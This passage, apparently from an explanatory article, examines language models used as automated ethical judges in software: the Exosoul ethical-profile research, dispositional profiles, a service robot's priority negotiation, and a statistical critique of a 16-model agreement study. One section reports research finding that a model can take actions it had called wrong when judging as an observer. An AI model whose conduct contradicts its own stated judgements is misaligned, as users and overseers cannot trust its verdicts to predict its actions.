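# Language models as ethical judgement engines in automated software

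## What does it mean to use a language model as an ethical judgement engine?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people know language models from chatbots, but other programs can use them too. A shopping assistant, or a tool that reviews a company's records, can send a language model a description of a situation and a question about what is morally at stake, then use the answer as one more input, like a price or a weather forecast. A language model used this way is an ethical judgement engine, or "the engine" for short.

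The language model takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict and a rationale. The verdict is an answer that a machine can read, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the rationale is a short text giving the reason. Other code then acts on the verdict or stores it. A chain of software steps like this, where each step's output is the next step's input, is called a pipeline, and often no person is involved at any step.

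Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE* (software engineering), tested 16 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see whether such models could serve as a component in larger software. Their published prompt gives the model a one-sentence scenario, with no examples or background. It asks which of three moral theories best applies, whether the action is morally acceptable under that theory (yes or no), and for a brief explanation. A script then extracts the three answers from the reply.

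The yes or no answer matters most because a program can branch on it but can't do much with a thoughtful paragraph.

Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague, gets some considerations and then makes up their own mind. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) evaluates models as "artificial moral assistants" of this sort. Its prompts have the model describe the consequences of each action open to a person in a moral dilemma, or turn a value into a precept that fits the case. A person reading a poor answer may notice the problem, but an ethical judgement engine's answer usually goes to an if-statement, so the software can act on it before anyone has checked it.

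The engine's verdicts are also distinct from the values a model shows in its own conduct. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap by comparing what a model calls right as an outside observer of a scenario with what it does as the agent in that scenario, where its action is logged. A model can take an action that it called wrong as an observer, so good verdicts are weak evidence of good behaviour, and vice versa. Software that uses a model only as a judgement engine depends on its verdicts, while software that has the same model judge and act also depends on its conduct.

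### Before an action, after it, and over time

The same model and prompt can do quite different jobs depending on where the call sits in the program.

The engine acts as a gate when it judges an action before the action is carried out. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype gate for an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks. The user picks rule sets, such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and rates each from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). The prototype intercepts each step the agent proposes and checks it against those rules and a "universal ethical floor" that no user can switch off. It can then allow the step, block it, suggest a compliant alternative or escalate, which means passing the decision to a person, in this case the user.

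Watson and colleagues report that the prototype cut harm scores by up to 98.3% on standard safety benchmarks, with models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Those benchmarks measure harmful outputs, so the figure is mostly evidence about the fixed floor and offers little evidence about whether the system applies anyone's dietary law correctly. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) puts a check at the same point in its design. One module supplies moral limits, another chooses an action, and a guard blocks any choice outside the limits. In one worked case, a therapy program proposes to phone someone to report foreseeable self-harm, and the guard must allow or block the call before the program makes it.

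Once an action has happened, the engine can only label it. In one scenario from Migliarini and colleagues, a freelancer has illegally downloaded expensive software to finish an urgent job. One model chose deontology as the relevant theory, explaining that the act "disregards others' intellectual property rights and moral principles". A program can store that explanation with its record of the event, where an auditor might later find it. The engine can also label the conduct of people or companies other than the user. For example, *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) uses language-model agents to go through the procedures by which California-registered data brokers let people request their data, and to look for manipulative design.

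Over time, software can combine the labels into an ethical profile, a stored, structured description of a user's ethical preferences that it consults when acting for that user. Migliarini and colleagues tested their models with this use in mind, as one part of a pipeline planned within Exosoul, an Italian research project. For example, a user might hand in a wallet containing €1,000 and no ID, then give a little money to Wikipedia after reading an appeal, as in two of their other scenarios. The engine would label each act separately, and a later module would combine the labels into a profile. The researchers tested only the labelling and did not build the later module.

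The effect of a mistake depends on how the software uses the judgement. If a gate wrongly blocks a purchase, the user is annoyed immediately and may complain. A wrong label goes unnoticed until somebody checks the log. A wrong entry in a profile can affect many later decisions, and the user may never connect them with the entry.

### Three theories as lenses

The three theories in the prompt are utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares them on a case where someone in need obviously should be helped.

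The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the view that only consequences matter and that the right action is the one that produces the most good. A utilitarian would help someone because helping maximises well-being.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts theories of that kind with deontology, which uses duties and rules to assess which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. A deontologist would help because a moral rule, such as "do unto others as you would be done by", calls for it.

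Virtue ethics puts moral character first. A virtue ethicist would help because helping is charitable or benevolent.

All three theories agree about the person in need, so the case is useful for teaching but doesn't show how they differ. They disagree about cases like the pirated software. A deontologist can object that the freelancer broke a duty, while a utilitarian might accept the download if enough good came of it. Migliarini and colleagues therefore treat the chosen theory as the perspective from which the model assesses the act, so choosing utilitarianism does not mean that the act is acceptable on utilitarian grounds.

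The verdict therefore depends on which ethical theory the model selects. Code that keeps only the "no" discards that information. A person who applied a different theory to the same act could reach the opposite answer, and neither the person nor the model would have made an error. The list of theories is also short, and the researchers mention that they left out care ethics and contractualism.

### What is left once the law is satisfied

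Many everyday choices are legal whichever option is taken. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) calls the reasoning about such choices soft ethics. It concerns what ought to be done after complying with existing regulation, over and above what the rules require, without trying to change them or get round them. Hard ethics, by contrast, is the reasoning about rights and duties that "makes or shapes the law", including reasoning that overturns bad law, as with apartheid in South Africa. Floridi draws the space for soft ethics as a trapezoid, with feasibility as the base, legal compliance and human rights as the two sides, and an open top.

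Soft ethics is appropriate only where the law is already morally good. Floridi thought the European Union met this condition but the United States did not, because hard ethics was still needed there to change regulation.

Floridi was writing mainly about companies and governments, but software researchers have applied his terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" to individual users. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) defines hard ethics as compliance with laws, norms and commonly accepted behaviour, and soft ethics as a person's own preferences, aspirations and desires. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) uses the terms in much the same way: system makers follow hard ethics as set out in legislation, and soft ethics should shape how each user interacts with the system.

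The term "soft ethics" changed meaning when software researchers adopted it. In its original sense, it concerns what a person *ought* to do, and a person can be wrong about that. Software researchers use it to mean what a person prefers, so the only possible mistake is to record the preference wrongly. Work on ethical profiles relies on this second sense, in which hard ethics is what law and shared norms require of everyone and soft ethics covers the choices left to the individual.

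*The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* gives a small example of an ethical problem that remains even when nobody breaks a rule. A program that serves a queue strictly in order of arrival is lawful and, by most standards, fair. But it may also prevent a user from giving up their place to an older woman further back. The developer's idea of fairness has then replaced the user's.

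### A traveller accepts all cookies

In one of Migliarini and colleagues' scenarios, a traveller buying a flight online clicks "accept all cookies". Cookies are small files that let websites recognise and track visitors. Accepting them is legal, so the choice belongs to soft ethics. Software that is building a profile of the traveller then has to decide what the click indicates about the traveller's values.

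The traveller who clicked "accept" may not mind tracking, or may mind a good deal but have been afraid of losing the fare, or may have looked for a "reject" button and given up. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites research in which highlighted "accept" buttons, hard-to-find options and preselected choices significantly influenced what people chose. It also cites a 2023 study of a banner that offered a real choice, where 24% of users accepted everything, 21% rejected everything and 33% customised their settings. Since people given a real choice choose differently, a click probably carries some information about the person, though how much depends on the banner.

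It is easier to separate the two influences in software agents than in people, because one can run the same agent on different banners. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) asked agents to summarise the headline article on a copy of an Austrian news site, ten times per banner. GPT-4o never accepted cookies when the banner was a footer it could ignore, but accepted them in 8 of 10 runs when the banner blocked the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted cookies on both banners every time. No model accepted them on a third banner with crudely manipulative wording, and none ever opened the detailed settings. Inferring GPT-4o's attitude to privacy from its clicks would therefore have given opposite answers for the footer and the blocking banner. Newer models may well behave differently.

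If the traveller had left the booking to an agent like those in the experiment, the click in the log would be the agent's rather than the traveller's.

### Three promises and a worry

Migliarini and colleagues expect engines to make ethical reasoning in software "scalable, auditable, and adaptive".

Scale is the most plausible of these. Alfieri and colleagues' questionnaire on moral preferences has thirteen scenarios and took people 26 minutes on average, or two minutes per scenario. Nobody will spend two minutes explaining their values at every cookie banner, but an engine can assess each situation without user input.

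The case for auditing depends on the rationale, a sentence of explanation that comes with each verdict. The software can store it, and a person can read it afterwards.

Adapting to the user means that the profile changes as the user does. Migliarini and colleagues propose, as future work, a loop in which the system suggests a moral reading, the user confirms, edits or rejects it, and the profile updates. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which discusses AI agents that predict a user's consent choices, points out that prediction takes a lot of data about the user. To have a program look after their personal data, the traveller would have to share personal data with it.

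The main worry is that the engine will impose its own moral stance, meaning the stable pattern in how it weighs moral considerations against one another. Alfieri and colleagues explicitly do not want to impose any conduct on the user. Donati and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* that handing decisions to autonomous systems is convenient but takes away people's autonomy, and they want software that restores some of it. An engine could unintentionally work against that aim. The three-question prompt asks whether accepting the cookies was acceptable, but not why the traveller accepted them. For the same choice, a model that gives privacy great weight may return "unacceptable", and the profile may then describe the traveller as careless, while a model that gives convenience more weight may return "acceptable", and the profile may describe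 the traveller as content with tracking. The software would then book the next flight according to whichever description it had stored.

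## How does such software build an ethical profile of a user?

The Exosoul project, based at the University of L'Aquila, aims to put a personal layer of software, called an exoskeleton, between each user and the digital systems they deal with. The exoskeleton would answer consent forms and similar requests on the user's behalf, and step in when an interaction conflicts with the user's ethics or privacy preferences. It needs an ethical profile of the user for both tasks.

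Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022), in *Exosoul*, made the first attempt to build an ethical profile of a user. In their plan, each new user fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns them a default profile. A program then examines the websites and apps that the user opens. When an ethical question comes up, the program passes it to an inference engine, gets an answer based on the profile, and fills in a form or acts accordingly. The user stays involved to confirm the choices, and a feedback interface gradually turns the default profile into a customised one.

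An ethical profile is hard to build because people's ethical preferences change with the situation. Migliarini and colleagues point out that users can't realistically state their preferences for each new situation. A questionnaire covers perhaps a dozen situations, so the software has to use those answers to infer the user's preferences in all the others. Much of Exosoul's research is about how to do this.

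### Sorting people into types

In their 2022 study, Alfieri and colleagues tried to build profiles from personality. If people with similar personalities behave alike online, the software only has to identify a user's type. The researchers recruited 330 people at the University of L'Aquila, excluded 13 with extreme scores and analysed the remaining 317, whose average age was 20.5.

The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and measured seven things. Two were ethical positions: idealism (roughly, holding to absolute principles and avoiding harm to others) and relativism (judging by the situation and the consequences). Four were personality traits: honesty/humility, conscientiousness, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The last was normativism, a worldview in which values come from external norms such as law and order.

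An algorithm then grouped people with similar scores. The data suggested two clusters, which the researchers named "virtuous" (210 people) and "opportunist" (107 people). They also ran the algorithm with four clusters, to match a psychological theory that classifies people as high or low on both idealism and relativism. They named these "legalist", "sensible", "virtuous" and "opportunist".

To test whether the clusters predicted behaviour, the researchers had also asked participants how often they did things such as using a friend's photo without permission, running unlicensed software, or reading a website's privacy policy before registering. With two clusters, the opportunists reported more privacy violations, more copyright infringement and less caution than the virtuous. All three differences were statistically significant.

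The differences between clusters were also small. The published test statistics imply that cluster membership accounts for about 8% of the variation in privacy violations, 9% in copyright infringement and 2% in caution. A randomly chosen opportunist would report more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous participant about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Dividing participants into four clusters worked hardly any better, accounting for about 7%, 8% and 4% of the variation in the same measures, and three of the four clusters did not differ from one another on privacy violations.

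The study also used a statistical procedure that assigned 98% of participants to the correct one of the two clusters, but the procedure relied on the same seven scores that had defined the clusters. The result is evidence that the clusters are distinct, but it doesn't show how their members behave online. Participants also reported their own behaviour in the same questionnaire, so anyone who wanted to look good could have skewed their answers in both parts.

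### What would you do, and why?

By 2023 the group had stopped sorting users into ethical types. Alfieri and colleagues blamed the "poor predictive powers" of the earlier questionnaire and concluded that a label such as idealistic or Machiavellian does not determine how someone will act in a particular case. They also found the labels judgemental, since calling a user an opportunist assumes some standard of conduct.

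People answering a new questionnaire say whether they would take a certain action in each of thirteen everyday scenarios. For each scenario, they then rate from 1 to 5 how much four reasons influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience, and respect for the law.

The reasons are included because a choice alone doesn't reveal the motive, as with the traveller's click on "accept all". In one scenario, ripe fruit hangs in a private park with an open gate and nobody around. One person might leave the fruit alone out of respect for the law and another for fear of embarrassment.

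The researchers designed each scenario to bring out a particular reason and tested the scenarios in a pilot that 88 people completed. In the fruit scenario, 76 of them refused to steal, and respect for the law got an average weight of 4.04. In another, 14 people would not tell an acquaintance about a damaging lie, and they gave the consequences for themselves an average weight of 4.36. The researchers took both results as signs that the scenarios worked.

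The case is weaker than it looks, because personal experience scored as high as or higher than the reason each scenario was expected to bring out. It averaged 4.01 in the first scenario and 4.43 in the second. It scored high almost everywhere, which the researchers admit makes it uninformative. They plan to replace it with one question about how gratifying the choice is and another about how the choice makes the person look to others.

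The pilot also did not compare anyone's answers with their behaviour, so it did not show whether the new questionnaire predicts behaviour any better than the old one, which was abandoned because it predicted poorly.

### Storing answers as dispositions

Even with better questions, the software has only thirteen answers, which don't cover many of the situations it could encounter. The philosophers in the group proposed using dispositions to extend the answers to those situations.

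A disposition is a property that a thing displays only in the right circumstances. A glass in a cupboard is fragile, but it breaks only if something happens to it, such as a fall onto a hard floor. Philosophers call the fall the stimulus and the breaking the manifestation. In the simplest analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would show the manifestation whenever the stimulus occurred. For helpfulness, the stimulus is that somebody needs help, and the manifestation is helping.

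People are less predictable than glasses. A kind person who feels overwhelmed at work may be short with everyone and still be kind. Such cases are a standard objection to the simple analysis. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) keep a version of the analysis by assuming that the stimulus includes every relevant condition. This assumption works in theory, but in working software somebody has to list the conditions.

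The group's first version, from 2024, was rather crude. Donati and colleagues classified scenarios by which of the four reasons each one put pressure on. Each reason is either under pressure or not, which gives 16 categories, and a user's preference in one scenario applies to every other scenario in the same category. Taking fruit and downloading pirated software would fall into the same category if both put pressure only on respect for the law.

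This version also needed a way to check that a user's answer was consistent with their reasons. If a user would steal the fruit and gives the law a low weight, the system stores a disposition to defy the law, but if the user gives the law a high weight, the system treats the combination as inconsistent and stores nothing. The researchers called this check a "moral oracle" and assumed for the time being that it existed.

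The 2026 version uses arithmetic instead of an oracle. The questionnaire's designers describe each setting as a list of true-or-false facts, such as "private property" and "no one observing". They also give each possible action four scores from 1 to 5, one each for consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms and personal experience. In the worked example, taking a fruit scores (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it scores (5, 2, 5, 4).

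Suppose a user would take the fruit and explains this with the weights (1, 5, 1, 5). The software compares the user's weights with the designers' scores for that action. For each of the four positions it takes the smaller number and the larger number, then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75

Identical answers would give 1. The threshold in the example is 0.7, so this answer passes and the software stores a disposition: in this setting, the user tends to choose an action scored (1, 4, 1, 3) over one scored (5, 2, 5, 4). Because the entry doesn't mention fruit-picking itself, it can apply to other actions with similar scores.

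However, the software stores the designers' scores and uses the user's own weights only for the check. A user with unusual reasons may fail it. For example, someone who takes the fruit for a hungry neighbour might give the weights (5, 1, 1, 4). The formula then yields 6/14, or about 0.43, and the software stores nothing. The check should catch careless answers, but it also excludes people whose moral reasoning the designers did not foresee, and a personal profile would be most useful to them.

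Donati and colleagues give an example of a case the software has not seen before. A digital assistant is holding its user's place in an electronic queue, and a person in a wheelchair is also waiting. The assistant can offer to swap places or do nothing. If the user's profile contains a choice made in a similar setting, between actions with similar scores, the assistant picks the action that matches that choice, which in this example is offering to swap.

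The researchers deliberately let whoever builds the system decide how similar a stored setting must be to count as a match. If nothing matches exactly, the assistant might do nothing, choose at random, or use the stored setting with the fewest differing facts. Counting facts is risky because some matter much more than others. In the researchers' example, moving the fruit trees from private to public property changes only one fact, but the social-norms score for taking a fruit rises from 1 to 3.

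The approach assumes that people act consistently in similar settings. When someone doesn't, the researchers presume that something interfered with the person's disposition. This is sometimes true, but the model is hard to refute if every wrong prediction can be attributed to interference. The 2026 paper contains no data from users, so nobody has yet tried to refute the model.

### From a click to a profile

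Dispositions still start from a questionnaire. Migliarini and colleagues propose replacing it with a pipeline that uses a language model to build an ethical profile from recordings of the user's activity. The traveller who accepted all cookies while buying a flight is a good test of this design.

Suppose the cookie banner covers the page, with a bright "accept all" button and a small grey link to the settings. The traveller opens the settings, scrolls for a while, goes back and clicks "accept all".

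**Multimedia input** is video, audio and text collected from the user's activity or surroundings. In this example it might be a screen recording, which would show the traveller's hesitation and the banner's design, but not what the traveller was thinking or that the fare had gone up the day before.

**Input conversion** turns the recording into symbols that a program can handle, perhaps "banner shown", "settings opened" and "accept all clicked". Unless the designers provided symbols for them, it loses the size and colour of the buttons, as well as the long scroll through the settings, which was the best evidence that the traveller cared about privacy.

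**Input summarisation** condenses the symbols into a short prompt. In the researchers' test, the whole scenario was "A traveler accepts all cookies when buying a flight online." It no longer mentions the visit to the settings or what else the traveller could have done. Under the dispositional account, the software would not be able to store anything from this sentence alone, because a disposition in that account is a choice from a known set of actions.

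**The ethical interpreter** is the engine, and it answers the three-question prompt. Its verdict has no degrees, so a trivial lapse and a grave wrong both get a "no". The rationale explains the model's own judgement, unlike the reasons in the 2023 questionnaire, which users gave for their own choices.

**Agreement measurement** compares several such readings, for instance from different models. If 11 of 16 models answer "unacceptable" and the software passes on only the majority verdict, it loses the five dissenting readings. Recording the 11 to 5 split is better, since a close split can trigger escalation. But the split measures how far the models agree about a sentence, and they could all agree without any information about this traveller.

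**The ethical profile generator** combines the interpreter's outputs into a profile, but Migliarini and colleagues do not specify how. If it simply counted verdicts, the profile would omit the flight, the banner and the date, and any earlier mistake would stay in the profile because those details would not be there to check it against.

Some loss of context is unavoidable and even desirable, because a profile that kept every screen recording would be useless for quick decisions and alarming for privacy. The problem is that the software discards most of the context before the case reaches the interpreter, the first component with any capacity for ethical judgement. The summarising step therefore has to identify which details are morally relevant, which is a good part of the interpreter's job.

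The tests, including the comparison between models, covered only the interpreter. They used sentences that people had adapted from questionnaire items, so they did not involve the conversion or summary steps. The models' fairly high agreement is therefore evidence only about how the interpreter handles clean input.

Other research does use a language model to produce whole profiles. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025), ten people played themselves in a role-playing game about digital privacy. In one scene, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account, and the players decide whether to spend time helping him. A customised version of ChatGPT-4o then wrote a moral profile of each player from their diaries, the researcher's notes and a group discussion. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new dilemmas, and the researchers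 compared their answers with the model's predictions from the profiles.

De Ninno presented this approach at a project meeting in March 2025, according to Exosoul's own list, but it is intended for a different problem, which is helping software designers understand their users. The two game sessions lasted about 84 and 126 minutes, so the method takes users far longer than the questionnaire did. The profile is also a paragraph of prose, and the prompt instructed the model to avoid statements of the form "the user is X", because De Ninno and colleagues think values make sense only in context. That suits designers, but a program that has to decide about cookies in a fraction of a second needs something more structured.

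### Alice, Bob and the robot

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) defines a profile with that kind of structure. Two of the researchers, Memon and Autili, also worked on the interpreter test. The robot in the paper guides people around public places such as shopping malls, and has to decide what to do when a second person asks for help while it is still serving the first.

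Formally, an ethical profile is a pair (D, R). D is a set of dispositions, which are simple rules about whom to put first, and R is a set of orderings of D, one for each context. For dispositions d and e, d ≤ e means that the user gives e at least as much priority as d in the given context. The orderings are partial, so they may leave some pairs uncompared. In practice, the user ranks each disposition from 1 to 5, and the ordering follows the ranks. These dispositions have none of the detailed settings and scored actions that Donati and colleagues use.

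Two fictional users have these ranks:

| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot is urgently taking Alice and her small child to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. The robot settles the conflict by negotiating with itself. It makes an offer for one user and evaluates it with the other user's ranks, then swaps roles, revealing one more fact about a user each time. An offer succeeds if it scores higher than anything the receiving user could put forward.

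Bob's offer, that he is elderly, comes first because he interrupted. It is worth 2 by Alice's ranks, and her own case is worth 7 (4 for the child and 3 for the urgency), so the robot rejects it. The robot then makes an offer for Alice, that she has a small child. This is worth 5 by Bob's ranks, and his own case is worth only 4, so the robot accepts the offer and carries on to the bathroom. Bob loses by his own values because his ranks apply to everyone, including him.

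The order in which the robot reveals facts can matter. If it had started with Alice's urgency, the comparison under Bob's ranks would have been 3 against 4. The robot would have had nothing further to reveal on Bob's side, so the negotiation would have ended without agreement. The robot would then have fallen back on a default rule such as first come, first served, which also favours Alice.

Adding up ranks also goes beyond what the formal profile contains. The ordering shows only that Alice puts parents with small children above elderly people and above disabled people. The sum treats her ranks as amounts, so someone who is both elderly and disabled scores 2 + 2 = 4, the same as a parent. Alice may not consider the two equal, and nobody asked her whether she does.

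Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation with ten fictional users. For each of the 45 possible pairs, they worked out by hand who should win when either user interrupted the other. The robot matched all 90 expected outcomes, taking one to two seconds per decision. This is good evidence that the code follows the rule, but not that the rule or the ranks would suit real people. The researchers also warn that designers may build in their own ethics when they choose which dispositions a user can rank.

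This process uses no language model. Users provide their profiles through an app, and the researchers mention default profiles and learning from feedback as alternatives. The robot only looks up numbers and adds them, so anyone with access to the profiles can check its decision by hand. To supply such a robot with profiles automatically, the Exosoul pipeline would need a rule for turning verdicts into ranks, and neither group of researchers gives one. For example, if a model labels a cookie click "unacceptable", that does not determine whether the traveller would rank privacy at 2 or at 5.

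## Do language models agree with one another and with ethicists?

The interpreter is the only part of the Exosoul pipeline with test results, and they come from a single study. In that study, presented at a 2025 conference on automated software engineering, Migliarini and colleagues gave the same 30 scenarios to 16 language models and three ethicists. They concluded that the models are potentially viable as ethical interpreters inside larger software. Their main evidence was the models' average agreement, which was 73.3% on which moral theory to apply and 86.7% on whether the action was acceptable.

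Some of this seemingly high agreement would be expected by chance, because random answers match fairly often when there are only two or three options. Correcting for chance reduces the models' agreement on verdicts much less than their agreement on theories, and it leaves little evidence either way about whether they agree with ethicists.

### Sixteen models, three ethicists, thirty sentences

Each scenario is one sentence about something a person has already done. Migliarini and colleagues took some scenarios from the Exosoul questionnaire and based others on it, because its 2023 version had only thirteen.

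The sixteen models included some of the best known at the time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. But nine, including three versions of Meta's Llama, were small models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer. The averages therefore reflect small models at least as much as leading ones, and all sixteen models are now old.

Every model got the same prompt, which asked for a theory (the lens), a verdict and a brief explanation. The researchers tested only one wording of the prompt and kept the models' randomness setting low. The ethicists answered the same questions.

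For each scenario, the researchers then calculated the modal share, which is the fraction of judges who gave the most common answer. They calculated it separately for the theory and the verdict. If 12 of 16 models choose deontology, the modal share for the theory is 75%.

The researchers also examined the models' explanations, more than 95% of which were a single sentence. The models rarely used the same words, with an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. The researchers read a sample of 180 explanations and found that over 90% fitted the ethical theory the model had chosen. Most of the exceptions came from unusual or complicated cases, and a few models named virtue ethics but then argued from outcomes. The researchers had first removed outliers from the sample, so the true rate may be a little lower. A good fit shows that an explanation is coherent, but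 the explanation could still describe inaccurately how the model reached its verdict.

### Four scenarios in detail

The paper gives figures for four of the 30 scenarios. Converted from percentages to numbers of judges, they are:

| Scenario | Models' top theory | Models' verdict | Experts' top theory | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A freelancer illegally downloads expensive software for an urgent job | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 unacceptable | not given | not given |
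| A person helps a postal clerk assign queue numbers by hand | 7 of 16, utilitarianism | 16 of 16 acceptable | 2 of 3, virtue ethics | 3 of 3 acceptable |
| A user gives a small amount to Wikipedia after reading an appeal | 8 of 16, utilitarianism | 15 of 16 acceptable | 3 of 3, utilitarianism | 2 of 3 acceptable |
| Someone hands a wallet with €1,000 and no ID to the police | 12 of 16, deontology | 16 of 16 acceptable | 2 of 3, deontology | 2 of 3 acceptable |

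If all 16 models answered the piracy scenario, each of the three theories was chosen by at least four of them. The largest group had six models, so the only possible splits are 6–6–4 and 6–5–5. Migliarini and colleagues describe the models as split between deontology and utilitarianism, but a two-way split would have put at least eight models in one group.

Despite this three-way split, 15 of the 16 models called the download unacceptable. All three theories may condemn piracy, or the models may have been inclined to reject piracy anyway, with the theory having little effect on the verdict. The models were prompted to give the theory before the verdict, but they may not have used the theory to reach it. One way to test this would be to give each model all three theories in turn and see whether its verdict changed.

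In the clerk scenario, the models and experts all approved of helping, but the models leaned towards utilitarianism and the experts towards virtue ethics. One model's rationale was that the act "promotes efficiency". One expert chose virtue ethics "if the act was in the nature of the individual", which makes the answer depend on the helper's motives. Some of the disagreement may come from the prompt's wording, because the theory that "best applies to this situation" could mean the one that best explains why the person acted or the one that best shows whether the act was right.

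In the Wikipedia scenario, all three experts chose utilitarianism but split on whether the donation was acceptable. One commented, though, that "all theories could apply with different reasons". Almost all of the models approved of the donation, although half of them chose a theory other than utilitarianism.

More strangely, one of the three experts answered that handing a lost wallet to the police was not acceptable. An ethicist probably doesn't think this is wrong. The expert may have meant that the act did not satisfy the chosen theory, or may have read the question in some other way. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to assume that the experts' answers are correct.

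The scenarios were also easier to judge than the questions they came from. One item in the 2023 questionnaire by Alfieri and colleagues asked whether respondents would donate to Wikipedia, and only 10 of 88 said yes. Migliarini and colleagues turned it into a statement that someone had donated and asked whether this was acceptable. Almost everyone thinks it is acceptable to give Wikipedia a little money, presumably including most of the 78 people who wouldn't do it. The new question therefore gets mostly "yes" answers, which makes it less useful for a profile that has to distinguish people with different preferences.

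### How often would random answers agree?

Modal share can never be zero, because some answer is always the most common. Its minimum and the score that random answers would get both depend on the number of judges and the number of options.

The smallest case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose three experts each pick one of three theories at random. There are 27 equally likely combinations. In 3 of them all the experts agree, in 18 exactly two agree, and in 6 they all differ. The average modal share is therefore

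(3 × 1 + 18 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3) / 27 = 17/27 ≈ 63%

With two options instead of three, there are 8 combinations. All three experts agree in 2 of them and two agree in the other 6, so the average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 2/3) / 8 = 75%.

The same method works for 16 models. With three theories, there are about 43 million combinations, and the largest group has 7.33 models on average. With two verdicts, there are 65,536 combinations, and the largest group has 9.57 models on average.

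| Judges and options | Lowest possible modal share | Average if answers are random |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models, 3 theories | 37.5% | 46% |
| 16 models, 2 verdicts | 50% | 60% |
| 3 experts, 3 theories | 33% | 63% |
| 3 experts, 2 verdicts | 67% | 75% |

By this standard, the models' choice of theory looks poor in three of the four published scenarios. The piracy scenario's 37.5% is the lowest possible value, and random answers would produce it about a quarter of the time. The clerk scenario's 43.75% is also below the random average. The Wikipedia scenario's 50% is slightly above it, but random answers would do at least that well 38% of the time. The three scenarios together average 43.75%, slightly below the random average.

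In the wallet scenario, by contrast, 12 or more models would choose the same theory only about once in 420 tries if they answered at random, so the models do tend to connect returning lost property with duty.

The models also agree on the verdicts far more than they would by flipping coins. Sixteen coin flips would split 15–1 or 16–0 about once in 1,900 tries, and all four scenarios have such a split. But a shared habit could produce nearly as much agreement. If every model answered "acceptable" 80% of the time without reading the scenario, their modal share would average about 80%, not far below the study's 86.7%. Ruling this out requires knowing how often the models answered "acceptable" overall and whether their answers changed from one scenario to another.

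The experts' agreement is hard to distinguish from chance. Migliarini and colleagues report that agreement on theories was "often around two-thirds", but three people choosing at random would also get exactly two-thirds most of the time. They interpret this level of agreement as reasonable pluralism rather than poor performance, and they could be right, since the theories overlap and the question is vague. On the verdicts, two of the three published expert results are 67%, the lowest value possible.

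Comparing the two groups' percentages directly is also misleading. By chance alone, roughly 67% of the experts would choose the same theory, whereas the same percentage among the models would be strong evidence of agreement.

Statisticians usually correct for chance with a coefficient such as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. In the wallet scenario, 16 models make 120 pairs. The 12 models that chose deontology form 66 matching pairs, and the other four add at most 6, so observed agreement is at most 72/120, or 60%. If the three theories are equally popular, chance agreement is 33%, and kappa is at most 0.40. The same calculation for piracy gives a kappa of about −0.05.

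Even these kappa values are too high if models prefer some theories regardless of the scenario, because this would raise the agreement expected by chance. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) offers evidence of such preferences, finding that models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 favoured certain theories, especially act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology.

Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that modal share is a deliberately simple measure and "not a gold-standard agreement coefficient". However, they colour-code their results as strong, fair or divergent using thresholds inspired by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The same set of random theory choices can have a modal share of 46% and a kappa of 0, so applying thresholds meant for kappa to modal shares makes agreement look stronger than it is.

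### What do 73.3% and 86.7% count?

These results cover only four of the thirty scenarios, and most of them are much lower than the overall averages. If 73.3% is the average share of answers that chose the most common theory, it is far above the 46% expected from random answers, and the models agreed well on most scenarios.

It isn't clear that the number means this. Migliarini and colleagues first define the theory rate as the percentage of scenarios for which the models selected the same theory, and later as the share of models that chose the most common theory for a scenario. In the results they call the same 73.3% "pairwise model agreement", which would normally mean the percentage of pairs of models that matched. The acceptability rate has the same problem. Random choices of theory would give a theory rate of almost 0% under the first definition, 46% under the second and 33% under the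 third.

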